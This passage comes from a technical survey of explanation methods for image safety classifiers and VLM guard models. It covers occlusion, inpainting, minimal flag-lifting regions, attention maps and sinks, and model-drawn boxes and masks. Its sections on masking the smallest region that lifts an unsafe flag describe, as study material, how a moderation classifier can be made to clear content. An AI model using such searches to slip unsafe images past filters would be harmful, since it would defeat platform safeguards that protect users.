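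A safety classifier has no "crossword puzzle" class that would reveal the problem. The holes would just raise or lower the unsafe score, and the person running the test might mistake that change for the importance of the region. A classifier trained on explicit pictures from the web was probably trained on many with black bars or blurred patches over the body, so a black or blurred filling might itself raise the unsafe score. Two simple controls are to hide regions of the same size elsewhere in the picture and to put the same mask on harmless pictures. If the score changes as much in those tests, the filling is causing the change.

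Transformers allow cleaner removal because they process an image as a set of patches and can run with some of them left out. Jain and colleagues found that a vision transformer kept its original prediction even after they dropped large parts of the image. Retraining ResNet-50 on images with half of the patches masked also reduced the bias, but the test then uses a different classifier from the one that flagged the image. Dropping patches requires access to the model's code. It should suit CLIP-based filters and perhaps guard models, provided it happens before the first layer, where the tokens begin to mix.

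When a black rectangle covers part of an image, a vision-language model may treat the rectangle as part of the scene. In one test in *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025), Qwen2.5-VL correctly reported a truck after some regions were removed, but added that the truck was partly behind "a large black shape that appears to be edited into the photo".

#### Inpainting and edited pictures

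Inpainting avoids visible holes, and it also changes what the test measures. Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, argue that blur and noise reveal how a classifier responds to images unlike its training data. They wanted to know how it would respond if the region held something plausible. That is an average over everything that could have been there, given the rest of the picture:

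$$f(x_{\setminus R}) = \mathbb{E}_{x_R \sim p(x_R \mid x_{\setminus R})}\big[f(x_{\setminus R},\, x_R)\big]$$

A generative model supplies samples of $x_R$. For the sauce on the apron, most samples would be clean cloth, so the reviewer could see from the average score how the classifier rates the same cook with a clean apron. The average is less helpful for the knife. A blade is the most plausible thing to fill the gap beside a hand closed around a handle, so the model may well generate another knife.

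The early inpainters also failed when too little of the picture was left. Agarwal and Nguyen found that the 2018 model they used, when given only a bird, filled the background with feathers and beaks. Image editors have improved greatly since then, but their output still needs checking. In *SafetyPairs*, Helbling, Palaskar and colleagues (2025) used an editing model to change only the feature that made a picture unsafe, such as an insulting gesture. Their automatic check rejected 72% of the edits for failing to change the right things, and they rejected 23% of the remainder by hand. This left 1,510 pairs, each with an unsafe picture and a safe copy.

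These pairs amount to a removal test on the violation region, and several VLMs often gave both pictures the same verdict. Usually the model called both safe, which means it had missed the violation. The next most common error was calling both unsafe. The flag stayed after the violation was gone, so something else in the picture was enough to keep it there. GPT-4o classified 63.1% of the pictures correctly, compared with 68.1% on the dataset they came from. The models in this test date from 2025 or earlier, and newer guard models may do better.

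However, a newer result suggests that VLMs still have trouble detecting when something is missing. Luo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *MissingBench-Verified*, removed one essential part from each of 452 photographs of objects, such as the handlebar of a bicycle or the spout of a kettle, and asked nine VLMs released in 2026 whether the part was visible. The models correctly answered "not visible" for 40% to 70% of the edited photographs, compared with 98% for people. The same models were right on at least 94% of the original photographs, so they could recognise the parts when they were present.

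An unchanged verdict after inpainting is therefore ambiguous. If a guard model still flags the cook once the knife is gone, the knife may be irrelevant, or the model may infer a knife from the cook's grip and the chopping board. In both cases the model didn't need the knife's pixels to flag the image, but only in the first is the flag unrelated to knives. Luo and colleagues tested parts of objects and didn't test moderation, and the absence of a whole knife may be easier to detect than the absence of a bicycle's handlebar. Asking the guard model what the cook is holding would be a quick check for whether it infers a knife.

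Letting the editor change any part of the image is worse. *Counter-DECEIVR* (2026) edits faces until a deepfake detector changes its verdict. With no limit on where the edits went, it succeeded in 100% of cases, but they were so widespread that they no longer identified what the detector had relied on. Weighting the edits by a Grad-CAM map kept them in the regions that the map highlighted. Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and Sadlej (2024), in *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint*, go further and allow changes only inside a region chosen in advance. In a useful control in *Counter-DECEIVR*, passing the faces through the generative model without steering them towards the other verdict changed none of the detector's decisions, so the re-encoding didn't cause the flips.

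### The smallest region that lifts the flag

A ranking of regions by importance doesn't tell the cook what would have to be different for the photograph to pass. For that one needs the *counterfactual region*, the smallest set of segments whose removal lifts the flag. Vermeire and Martens define a slightly weaker condition. For a picture $I$ in class $c$ and a classifier $C$, they look for a set of segments $E$ such that

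$$C(I \setminus E) \neq c \quad\text{and}\quad C(I \setminus E') = c \;\text{ for every } E' \subset E$$

Removing all the segments in a set must change the classifier's verdict, and removing only some of them must leave it unchanged. An image can have several sets of different sizes that meet both conditions, and the smallest is the counterfactual region.

At a threshold of 0.5, the counterfactual region in the cook's photograph is the sauce. Removing both the sauce and the knife also lifts the flag, but removing the knife is unnecessary. If the operator raises the threshold to 0.9, the photograph is still flagged at 0.91, but hiding the knife alone lowers the score to 0.86, so the knife becomes a counterfactual region too. At a threshold of 0.28, hiding either object alone is not enough, but hiding both lowers the score to 0.25 and lifts the flag. Only the threshold changes across these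 cases. A reviewer who sees only the outline of the region, without the scores and the threshold, can't tell whether the region was a decisive cause of the flag or only slightly raised a borderline score.

Testing every combination of segments is rarely possible, since 25 segments have more than 33 million combinations. Vermeire and Martens search step by step. They remove each segment separately, and if no single removal changes the class, they take the segment that lowered the score most and try removing it together with each of the others. They keep expanding the most promising set until the class changes. With a linear classifier, the result always meets their definition. With a neural network, a segment removed early may turn out to be unnecessary once others are removed, so they recommend testing all the subsets of the result, which takes another 1,022 runs for a set of ten segments.

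One can also search for the smallest region that keeps the flag when everything else is replaced. Chang and colleagues compared this method with removal and found more spurious specks in the maps from removal. They suspect that many odd little changes can lower the score of a class, whereas few can raise it. The smallest region that keeps the flag could be very informative when the flag is wrong. If the classifier still flags the picture as "violence" when only a red patch is left on a neutral background, it doesn't need a weapon, a wound or even a person to do so.

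### Lifting flags on unsafe pictures

Bethany and colleagues ran the main experiment of this kind on safety classifiers in 2024. They wanted to cover just enough of an unsafe picture to spare moderators and investigators the worst of it, without hiding details that an investigation might need, such as tattoos or landmarks.

The search described in the previous section masks superpixels in the order of a FullGrad heat map until the unsafe score falls below 0.5 or ten are masked. Following the heat map limits the search to at most ten classifier runs, and successful searches typically needed to mask five or six superpixels. The search doesn't then restore superpixels to check whether each was necessary, so the masked area can be larger than the counterfactual region.

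The method for dividing the picture mattered far more than the choice of heat map, and BASS gave the best results. It describes every pixel by its position and colour, groups the pixels into bell-shaped clusters, and adapts the number of clusters to the detail in the picture. The table shows the share of flags removed with each method, and then the average share of the picture masked.

| Method of dividing the picture | Sexually explicit | Cyberbullying | Self-harm |
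|---|---|---|---|
| BASS | 90.6%, masking 35.0% | 82.0%, masking 35.2% | 72.8%, masking 50.1% |
| SLIC | 76.6%, masking 33.0% | 60.0%, masking 25.9% | 33.4%, masking 26.3% |
| Watershed | 51.2%, masking 31.9% | 50.0%, masking 23.9% | 33.1%, masking 24.6% |
| SAM | 29.5%, masking 33.2% | 50.0%, masking 40.2% | 39.5%, masking 70.6% |
| Felzenszwalb | 19.9%, masking 12.2% | 20.5%, masking 17.6% | 38.4%, masking 47.5% |

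Some of the differences come from the limit of ten regions. The Felzenszwalb method often produces small pieces, and ten of them covered only 12.2% of the average sexually explicit picture. Area doesn't explain all of the differences, though. In that category, masks based on SAM, a model that outlines objects, were about as large as those based on BASS but removed less than a third as many flags.

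The study's introduction describes the result as segmenting "only the unsafe regions with an accuracy of 81.8%". That number is the average of BASS's three success rates, so it measures how often the flag was lifted. It doesn't measure overlap with unsafe content, which would require people to mark the unsafe region in each image. A search that covered a bedroom wall and left the naked person visible would count as a success if the classifier's score fell below 0.5.

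The masks covered 40.1% of the picture on average, and a serious concern is that some of the lifted flags could be a reaction to the masking itself. All three safety classifiers were versions of ResNet-50, and Jain and colleagues found that ResNet-50's predictions became mostly unrelated to the picture once a quarter of it was black. The SAM result for self-harm is evidence against this explanation, because masks that covered 70.6% of the picture on average lifted only 39.5% of the flags. If that average includes the failed searches, covering a large part of the picture isn't enough on its own to lift a flag.

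### Region search for vision-language models

Chen and colleagues adapted region search to models that answer in text. Their method, EAGLE, looks for regions that are enough to produce the answer and whose absence prevents it. For a guard model whose verdict is the single word "unsafe", the objective for a set of regions $S$ out of all regions $V$ is

$$F(S) = p(\text{unsafe} \mid S) + \big(1 - p(\text{unsafe} \mid V \setminus S)\big)$$

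The first term, the insight score, is the probability of the word when only $S$ is visible. The second, the necessity score, is high when hiding $S$ makes the word unlikely. For a longer answer, the method adds up these terms over the chosen words.

Suppose a guard model gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.70 when only the sauce is visible and 0.30 when only the sauce is hidden. The sauce scores $0.70 + (1 - 0.30) = 1.40$. If the probability is 0.20 when only the knife is visible and 0.86 when only the knife is hidden, the knife scores $0.20 + (1 - 0.86) = 0.34$.

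The algorithm divides the picture into superpixels, usually 64, and calculates $F$ for each one. It keeps the best one, tries adding each remaining superpixel to it, keeps the best pair, and continues until it has ranked them all. The heat map depends on how much each superpixel added to $F$ when the algorithm selected it. For $n$ superpixels this takes $\tfrac{1}{2}n^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}n$ evaluations, or 2,080 for 64, and each evaluation uses two versions of the picture.

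To compare EAGLE with other methods, Chen and colleagues restored regions to an empty picture in order of importance and averaged the probability of the answer across the steps to get an insertion score, where higher is better. Removing regions in the same order gives the deletion score, where lower is better. A later section discusses how far to trust these scores. For captions written by Qwen2.5-VL 7B, EAGLE's insertion score was 0.701, against 0.561 for the better of two gradient-based methods, and its deletion score was 0.460 against 0.507. When the model answered questions about pictures, which is closer to moderation, the lead was smaller, at 0.782 against 0.751 for insertion and 0.700 against 0.721 for deletion. Chen and colleagues attribute the smaller lead to answers that depend more on reasoning and language habits than on the picture.

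EAGLE's win in this comparison is unsurprising, because its objective is nearly the same as the test. Choosing an order that keeps the insight score high at every step raises the insertion score, and a high necessity score lowers the deletion score. The gradient methods don't optimize for either. In a more independent test, the brightest point of EAGLE's map for a word in a caption fell inside a human-drawn box around the object 77.9% of the time, compared with 67.3% for the best rival. However, that shows the map agrees with people, not that it shows what the model based its output on.

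EAGLE also needs far less memory than one of the gradient methods, at 17.7 GB against 96.9 GB for the captions. But it took about 3 to 13 minutes per picture, depending on the model and task, while the gradient methods took about a minute at most. That is too slow for a reviewer with a long queue, but still practical for someone investigating an appeal.

In the experiment that most resembles a wrong flag, Chen and colleagues asked models yes/no questions about whether an object was in the picture. For each wrong answer, they searched for the regions responsible and removed them until the model answered correctly. When they allowed at most 10% of the regions to be removed, EAGLE corrected slightly more than twice as many errors as the best competing method on each of three models. In one case, a model missed a spoon partly hidden behind a fork, then detected it once the head of the fork was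 removed.

Chen and colleagues already knew which answers were wrong in that experiment, but a reviewer doesn't. A search for the region that turns "unsafe" into "safe" would also succeed on a photograph of a real stabbing, by removing the wound. If removing a small region clears the flag, that isn't evidence that the flag was a mistake, so the reviewer still has to look at what was in the region.

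Guard models that write out their reasoning cause the same problem here as with gradients. EAGLE keeps the model's original words fixed, so if the model has already written about blood, hiding the sauce may barely change the probability of "unsafe". This problem didn't arise in the yes/no test because the answer was the first word. One can prompt a guard model for a verdict without reasoning, but that may not be the same decision as the one that led to the flag. One can also have the model write new reasoning for every masked image, but this makes each of the 2,080 evaluations much slower.

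## Attention maps

Region search can take thousands of extra evaluations per image, but an attention map needs almost none because a transformer already calculates attention weights when it processes the image. The map shows one token's attention weights for each patch, laid over the image. People often treat it as a record of where the model looked.

### High weight without influence

In each layer, a transformer has several attention heads that work in parallel. A head gives every token a query vector $q$, a key vector $k$ and a value vector $v$. The weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$ depends on how well the query of $i$ matches the key of $j$:

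$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the key vectors, and $o_i$ is the head's output for token $i$. The weights from each token add up to 1. A map of the weights leaves out the value vectors, which determine what each token contributes.

Suppose that, just before a guard model outputs its verdict on the cook's photograph, one attention head draws on three patches: a kitchen tile, the sauce and the knife. Their attention scores are 2, 1 and 0, which softmax converts to weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. With a weight of 1, their value vectors would add 0, 4 and 2 to the "unsafe" logit. With their actual weights, the sauce adds 0.98 and the knife adds 0.18, while the tile adds nothing even though it is the brightest patch on the attention map.

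The tile does lower the score indirectly, by taking attention weight away from the other patches. Without it, their weights would grow and the head's total contribution would rise from 1.16 to 3.46. But any patch with the same key would have the same indirect effect, whatever it showed.

### Which weights go into the map

The simplest map uses one head in one layer. The VLM Qwen3-VL-8B has 36 layers, each with many heads, so there are many possible maps, and they can highlight different parts of the image. In *SAGE*, Song and Yoo (2026) gave a VLM three prompts about the same photograph. In the early and final layers, attention fell on nearly the same places each time. In the middle layers, it moved to the menu board when they asked for the price of an espresso and to the clock when they asked for the time. It spread out when they asked for a description of the scene. Like that last prompt,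 a question such as "Does this content promote violence?" names no object, so a guard model's attention may also spread out.

Averaging over attention heads avoids having to pick one head. But Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021) argue in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* that a plain average distorts the map because heads differ in importance.

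An average within one layer also ignores the mixing in earlier layers. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout, which follows the weights back to the original patches. A token keeps its own content in each layer and adds what it takes in through attention. They therefore average the matrix of weights $W_\ell$ with the identity matrix $I$, then multiply the results for all $L$ layers:

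$$\tilde{A} = A_L A_{L-1} \cdots A_1, \qquad A_\ell = \tfrac{1}{2} W_\ell + \tfrac{1}{2} I$$

Suppose a two-layer network has, like CLIP, an extra token that gathers information from the patches. In the first layer, the apron's token gives 0.6 of its weight to the knife and 0.4 to itself, the knife's token gives all its weight to itself, and the extra token gives 0.4 to each of them and 0.2 to itself. In the second layer, the extra token gives 0.8 to the apron and 0.2 to the knife. Rollout averages each layer's weights with the identity matrix, to account for the residual connection, and then adds up every path from a patch to the final extra token. The knife gets $0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.4 \times 0.3 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.32$, and the apron gets 0.38. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) writes out a similar calculation. A map of the second layer alone would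 make the apron look four times as important as the knife, although much of what the apron's token passed on came from the knife.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small text model that predicts whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They blanked out each word in turn and recorded how much the prediction changed. The rank correlation with these changes was 0.29 for the last layer's raw attention weights and 0.71 for rollout. On a sentiment classifier, they compared both methods with gradients instead, and the correlations were only 0.09 and 0.13.

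Rollout still leaves out the value vectors, so the tile in the earlier example would stay bright. It also has no term for the verdict, so it gives the same map for "safe" as for "unsafe" and can't separate evidence for a flag from evidence against it. Abnar and Zuidema warn that in models that generate text, rollout gives more weight to tokens near the start of the sequence, because later tokens can attend to earlier ones but not the reverse. If such a model takes in an image's patches row by row, rollout would probably give more weight to the top of the image.

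Chefer and colleagues bring the verdict in by weighting attention with gradients. For each head $h$, they multiply every attention weight by the gradient of the verdict's score $y$ with respect to that weight, replace negative products with zero, and average over the $H$ heads:

$$\bar{A} = \frac{1}{H} \sum_h \left( \frac{\partial y}{\partial A_h} \odot A_h \right)^{+}$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. The method starts with an identity matrix $R$ and adds $\bar{A}R$ to it at each layer. In the example with the tile, the gradients are 0, 4 and 2, so the products are 0, 0.98 and 0.18, which equal the patches' contributions. In a real network, later layers can saturate and shrink these gradients. Dropping negative values also hides evidence against the verdict, as it does in Grad-CAM.

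Yuan and colleagues compared methods on Qwen3-VL-8B, a current VLM, and rollout's results were middling. Its deletion score on MMStar was 0.439, better than HETA's but worse than AttnLRP's. VTRACE, which did best, also starts from attention weights, but it multiplies each weight by a measure of how far the token's value vector pushed the receiving token in the direction it actually moved. Attention weights seem more useful as one factor in a calculation than as a map on their own.

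### Where to read the map in a guard model

In a VLM that generates text, each token can take in information only from earlier tokens. If the image comes before the policy and the question, the visual tokens can't depend on either. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* on two general-purpose VLMs, Qwen3-VL-8B and SmolVLM2-2.2B. Swapping the user's request for another of the same length changed the visual tokens by exactly 0.0 in every layer when the image came first, and by up to 155.7 when the request came first.

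If the rule came after the picture, a map of the attention between visual tokens would therefore be identical under a rule against violence and under the toddlers' app's ban on blades. A map of the verdict has to start from a later token, and the final token of the prompt is the earliest one that can draw on both the picture and the complete request. Whoever makes the map needs to know the order of the prompt, because some operators may put the policy before the picture and the question after it, and then the visual tokens can reflect the policy but not the question.

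When a classifier writes out its reasoning before its verdict, an attention map for the verdict token can miss the sauce, as gradients can. A map for the word "blood" in that reasoning would be closer to the point where the classifier used the image, but it would explain that word instead of the verdict.

### Attention sinks

Some tokens, called attention sinks, receive a large share of the attention regardless of the question. In language models, the first token of the text is often a sink. *BOS Summary* (2026) reviews several explanations, one of which is that a sink lets a head do almost nothing. A head's attention weights have to add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to collect can put its weight on a sink.

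Image patches can become sinks too. *See What You Are Told* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older VLM, attended to the same irrelevant patches whether it was processing the word "knife" or "cup". Most of these patches were in the background. Blocking attention from text to the sinks hardly affected the model's performance, while blocking attention to the same number of random patches caused a large drop.

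Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, measured sinks in ten newer VLMs. They used V\*, a benchmark where each question is about a small object with a known bounding box. They counted a patch as a sink if it lay outside the box and received at least 100 times the attention it would get under an even split. Seven models had strong sinks, and the researchers could remove them cleanly in four of those. In these four, the sinks would look bright on an attention map because they received 29% to 77% of the attention within the image, but they contributed only 3% to 16% of the attention output because their value vectors were small.

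Zhang, Martin and colleagues removed an attention sink by changing its key and leaving its value alone. Its attention weight went back to the first text token rather than to the other patches, so the answers barely changed. Before the edit, the patch with the most attention was never on the object in question.

| Model | Sinks per image | Sinks' share of attention within the image, at the layer where it peaks | Images where the top patch is on the object after removal |
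|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.9 | 66% | 47% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 4.9 | 73% | 41% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 1.5 | 24% | 72% |
| Pixtral-12B | 1.0 | 76% | 16% |

A developer could easily mistake a sink for a shortcut feature. If the map of the cook's photograph highlights a tile, the guard model might seem to flag kitchens, even though the tile contributes almost nothing. A quick check is to ask the model an unrelated question and see whether the map still highlights the same tile. When Zhang, Martin and colleagues replaced the question with a generic prompt, the set of sinks stayed almost the same.

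Whether sinks appear seems to depend most on the language model inside the VLM. InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B share a vision encoder but use different language models, and sinks receive 2% of the image attention in one VLM and 24% in the other. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) also found that the language model's sinks arise separately from the vision encoder's. A guard model probably inherits the sinks of the VLM it was built on, but these studies didn't test guard models.

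Deleting sinks from every map would be a mistake. In the Gemma-4 models, most layers attend only to a limited number of recent tokens, so they can't attend to the first tokens of the text. Image patches act as sinks instead, and their value vectors are of ordinary size. Editing them changed the output far more than in the other models and didn't clear the map. *BOS Summary* also cites work that finds structured information about the whole scene in sinks, and *Beyond the Sink Token* (2026) found that the direction of a sink's key affects how image and question tokens compete for attention. Even these sinks are a poor guide to location, because a bright background patch may hold a summary of the scene, in which case its brightness doesn't mean that its own pixels led to the flag.

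### Does attention explain a decision?

In 2019, researchers debated whether attention explains a text classifier's predictions. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that if it does, attention should agree with other measures of importance, and very different attention weights should produce a different prediction. They tested recurrent networks, an older design that processes words in order. Each network had one attention layer near its output.

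Neither condition held consistently. For film reviews, attention had a rank correlation of about 0.37 with gradients and 0.30 with the effect of removing each word. Jain and Wallace then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the prediction by at most 0.01. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the new ones highlighted "was", but the prediction was essentially the same. They concluded that one can't say the network made its prediction because it attended to "waste". But for hospital notes that the network classified as showing diabetes, where a few words are decisive, changing the attention did change the prediction.

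Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the network would never have produced those weights itself. Its attention layer was trained with the rest of the network, but Jain and Wallace detached it and chose new weights for each text separately. The average film review in the data has 179 words, so many different sets of weights can produce the same single output number. In their view, attention offers "an explanation; not the explanation", and finding another explanation doesn't make the first one false.

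For a fairer test, they trained a second network to match the first one's predictions while attending to different words. They used each network's attention weights to guide a simpler model that processes each word separately. On film reviews, this model scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the second network's weights. The original weights evidently held information about which words matter that the second network's weights lacked.

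But the second network classified the reviews as well as the original did, even though its attention was very different. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that this should worry anyone who wants a single faithful explanation from attention. Their defence of attention is strongest for plausible explanations, but a developer who wants to know what caused a wrong flag needs a faithful one.

Jain and Wallace could change attention weights with little effect on the prediction partly because of simple arithmetic. If two tokens have the same value vector, moving weight from one to the other doesn't change the layer's output. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) removes the parts of the weights that have no effect on a layer's output, so that patterns with the same output become identical. However, the tokens in that layer may already contain information from other parts of the input.

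The recent work on VLMs supports Jain and Wallace's warning and gives a mechanism for it. Zhang, Martin and colleagues redirected most of the image attention with little effect on the answers. When they forced the freed attention onto the image, attention to the object in question rose by up to 2.6 times, but accuracy stayed the same. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection applies to these edits too, since the model didn't produce the new weights, but not to the measurement of the sinks' small contributions, which needed no edit.

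Other interventions show that attention can affect answers. Kang and colleagues moved attention weight from sinks to other patches. When they did this only in heads that focus on the image, LLaVA-1.5-7B's score on GQA, a test of questions about pictures, rose from 62.0 to 63.5. When they did it in every head, the model could no longer produce usable answers. The size of a patch's attention weight is still an unreliable measure of its importance.

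Removing sinks can still make a map more useful. Zhang, Martin and colleagues gave VLMs a second look at a crop of the most-attended area. For Qwen3-VL-8B on V\*, the crop missed the object in 78% of cases with the raw map and 10% with the cleaned one. Those questions were about a specific object, whereas the cook's photograph contains no violence for a map to find. A cleaned map might well highlight the knife because the policy mentions weapons, even if the sauce caused the flag.

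## Boxes, masks and written reasons produced by models

Gradients, removal and attention are all used to infer a location from a model that outputs only a verdict. Many models can now output a location directly, as the corners of a box or the outline of an object, and guard models often add a sentence giving a reason. Linking a word or a judgment to a place in the image is called grounding. The result is easier to read than a heat map, because a box labelled "weapon" around the cook's knife needs little interpretation.

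Such a box is a model's estimate of the violation region, and the decision region may be somewhere else. In the cook's photograph, a request to find the weapon will probably return the knife even if the sauce caused the flag. The risk of a mismatch is greatest when one model flags the picture and another draws the box. If a CLIP-based filter raises the flag and a VLM then draws the box, the box does not depend on the filter's score and would be the same if the filter had reacted to the kitchen tiles.

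### Asking a VLM for a box

A VLM can write coordinates the same way it writes words. Given a prompt such as "Locate the drugs in the image", Qwen2.5-VL outputs four numbers that define a rectangle. This needs no extra network, but it works only if the model learned to give coordinates in training. *Malicious Image Analysis via Vision-Language Segmentation Fusion* (Hang, He and colleagues, 2025) tested similar prompts on other models. LLaVA-1.5 drew a box around the entire picture every time, and Llama 3.2 Vision replied that it couldn't draw boxes.

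A prompt like this also assumes that there is something to find. In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026) gave five VLMs 15,401 harmful requests, asking once for a written answer and once for a point or box. Most of the requests could be answered only by relying on a stereotype, such as which group of people in a neighbourhood uses drugs. One model wrote that there was "no direct evidence or claim within the image", but drew a box when the same request asked for one. On average, the models refused 75.9% of the stereotype requests in writing but only 16.7% when they had to point. VisionReasoner-7B, which writes out its reasoning before it gives a location, favoured refusal in that reasoning for 64.5% of these requests but returned a location for more than 99% of them.

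These tests measured refusal rather than moderation, but the stereotype requests resemble a wrong flag because nothing in the picture justifies an answer. So a box around the supposed violence in the cook's photograph would be weak evidence that the model had detected violence. Letting the model decline may not be enough. When Shayegani and colleagues told Qwen3-VL-8B that it could return placeholder coordinates, its refusal rate on requests to point at stereotypes fell from 15.0% to 11.8%. Fine-tuning on examples of refusals to give a location raised it to about 92%. A guard model meant to point at breaches probably needs training examples where the correct answer is no box.

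### Drawing a mask from an instruction

A box around a syringe that lies diagonally on a table contains mostly table, whereas a mask follows the syringe's outline. LISA, a model from 2023, draws masks from written instructions. Its VLM takes the image and the instruction and outputs a segmentation token. A decoder then combines that token's vector with features of the image to draw the mask. The instruction can require reasoning, such as finding the best place for a picnic. For moderation, one can give LISA the content policy and ask it to outline whatever violates it.

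LISA outputs only one segmentation token, so it often marks one harmful element and leaves out the others. In a photograph of a stabbing, it might outline the knife but not the wound.

### Cutting the picture into masks first

Hang and colleagues reverse the order. They divide the picture into objects without considering the policy, then use a VLM to score each object:

1. SAM outlines the objects in the picture, without naming them, to produce a set of masks. Masks that overlap by more than half are merged into one.
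2. The system ranks the masks by position, size and SAM's confidence in the outline. It keeps the top few, along with the inverse of each, which covers everything except that object.
3. It blacks out each mask in turn and asks a VLM, with the policy in the prompt, whether the picture contains harmful content. The score is the probability of "Yes" as opposed to "No", as in Shieldstral.
4. It fills each mask with its score, adds the masks together and rescales the result into a heat map.

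The third step occludes object-shaped regions of the image. The method can therefore provide evidence about the decision region, which a box requested afterwards can't, but only if the guard model that raised the flag also does the scoring. It needs only the model's logits, so it also worked with Llama 3.2 Vision, which couldn't draw boxes. Each region takes one to two seconds on a single GPU, and a picture typically has about ten regions, so the method is much faster than EAGLE's search through 64 superpixels.

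The printed formula doesn't match the description. Hang and colleagues describe a mask's contribution as the drop in the score when the mask hides its region, but the formula gives the score after the region is hidden. In the earlier occlusion example, the drops were 0.61 for the sauce and 0.05 for the knife, so the sauce should be much brighter on the map. The printed formula would instead give the sauce 0.30 and the knife 0.86, making the knife brighter. The published maps do highlight powder, a pill bottle and a bloodstained floor, so the code probably differs from the formula. The drop is therefore the right quantity to use when rebuilding the method.

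The ranking in the second step has a similar discrepancy. It is meant to favour large masks near the centre, on the assumption that harmful content is usually there, but the printed position term is the distance from the centre, which favours the edges. Even if the code does what the text describes, a small object at the edge may never get its own score, however much it affects the verdict, and the reviewer can't tell from the map that it wasn't tested.

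In one sexually explicit picture, the hair of the two people received the highest score. Hang and colleagues suspect that blacking out the hair damaged the meaning of the picture. If so, the map shows a reaction to the blacked-out area. If the code follows the printed formula, the high score would mean nearly the opposite, that the picture still scored as harmful without the hair. Either way, the map directs a reviewer to the hair, which breaks no rule.

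### How well the locations match human markings

Hang and colleagues gathered 790 harmful pictures of illegal activities, pornography, violence and extremism from existing collections and an image generator. Annotators drew a polygon around every object critical to the harmful meaning, usually one to five per picture. Experts calculated most of the results on random samples of 100 pictures, so the figures for individual categories are based on few examples.

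Recall is the share of the marked objects that a method found, and precision is the share of its highlighted regions that matched a marked object.

| Method | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| SAM masks scored by Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 85.8% | 78.1% |
| Boxes requested from Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 59.4% | 98.4% |
| LISA-13B | 54.8% | 87.0% |

The new method's precision is 20 percentage points lower than that of the boxes, although the abstract reports much higher recall "at comparable precision". More than one in five of its highlighted regions were wrong, compared with about one in sixty boxes. A platform that blurs harmful regions automatically might accept these errors in order to miss fewer regions. They are a bigger problem for a reviewer checking whether a flag is mistaken, because a highlight on something harmless can make a wrong flag look justified.

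The rules for counting a hit also favour the masks. An object counts as found if the heat map covers at least half of it, however far the highlight extends beyond the object. A box must have an intersection over union above 0.5, meaning that its overlap with the box around the marked object is more than half of the total area the two boxes cover. Suppose the box around a syringe covers 1,000 pixels. A 5,000-pixel highlight that includes the entire syringe is a hit, but a 5,000-pixel box that contains that box has an intersection over union of 0.2 and is a miss.

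Still, the scoring only partly explains the boxes' low recall. Experts judged only 30% of the boxes to be perfect. Another 51% of the boxes marked only some of the harmful content, 7% covered more than 80% of the picture, and 6% marked only harmless things. (These figures add up to 94%, so they are best read as approximate.) Qwen2.5-VL marked nothing in 11% of the harmful pictures.

The SAM-based method did best on extremism, with 100% recall, probably because flags and symbols have clear edges. It did worst on illegal activities, with 80.3% recall and 70.4% precision. A casino, for example, has no single object to outline. Without mask merging and the filtering that follows it, a picture had 30 to 50 masks instead of one to five. Recall and precision each fell by about a fifth, probably because a fragment such as one frightened eye gives the VLM little information by itself.

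Hang and colleagues judged Grad-CAM and attention maps on Qwen2.5-VL-7B by eye, without measuring recall or precision, and rejected both. Grad-CAM highlighted many harmless regions and made some sense only in the early layers. Attention from the final token, combined across all layers, showed no meaningful pattern, which is unsurprising because attention sinks can receive a large share of the attention. The maps were evidently poor at finding harmful objects, but they may still have been faithful to the model, since a faithful map highlights harmless regions whenever the model relied on them. Nobody tested this by hiding the highlighted regions and checking whether the model's output changed.

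The recall and precision figures have the same limitation, because they compare each method's output with human markings of the violation region. They would be the same even if the classifier had responded only to the backgrounds.

Hang and colleagues tested their system for false alarms on 100 ordinary photographs from ImageNet. It flagged one, a picture of a pistol. Few everyday photographs are as misleading as one of a kitchen knife in a cooking scene, which the researchers acknowledge their system might mark as violence.

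### Zooming in on regions

A preference for central masks can discard small objects near the edge of a picture, which is one reason to enlarge parts of the picture before judging it. *VMODA* (Bao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this with two additional models. One lists the people, objects and other elements in the picture, and the other draws a box around each. The system marks one box in red on the full picture, places an enlarged copy of the boxed part beside it and asks a VLM whether that part breaks the rule. It includes the full picture because a VLM that receives only a crop tends to guess what lies outside it. Zooming revealed a fight at the edge of a school surveillance image and blood on the head of a frightening figure, both of which the other tools had missed.

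If the full picture passes and an enlarged region then triggers the flag, the location comes from the decision procedure, which makes it better evidence than a box requested after the verdict. But any one region is enough to flag the picture, so each extra region adds another chance of a false flag. The complete system flagged between 8% and 30% of protest photographs with a violence score of zero, depending on the VLM, although some of these contained aggressive text or symbols.

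The accompanying reason is less directly connected to the decision. The system samples ten answers from the VLM, and a separate language model discards the refusals and merges the rest into one judgment with a justification. If four answers mentioned the knife and six mentioned blood, the reviewer might read a smooth paragraph about both.

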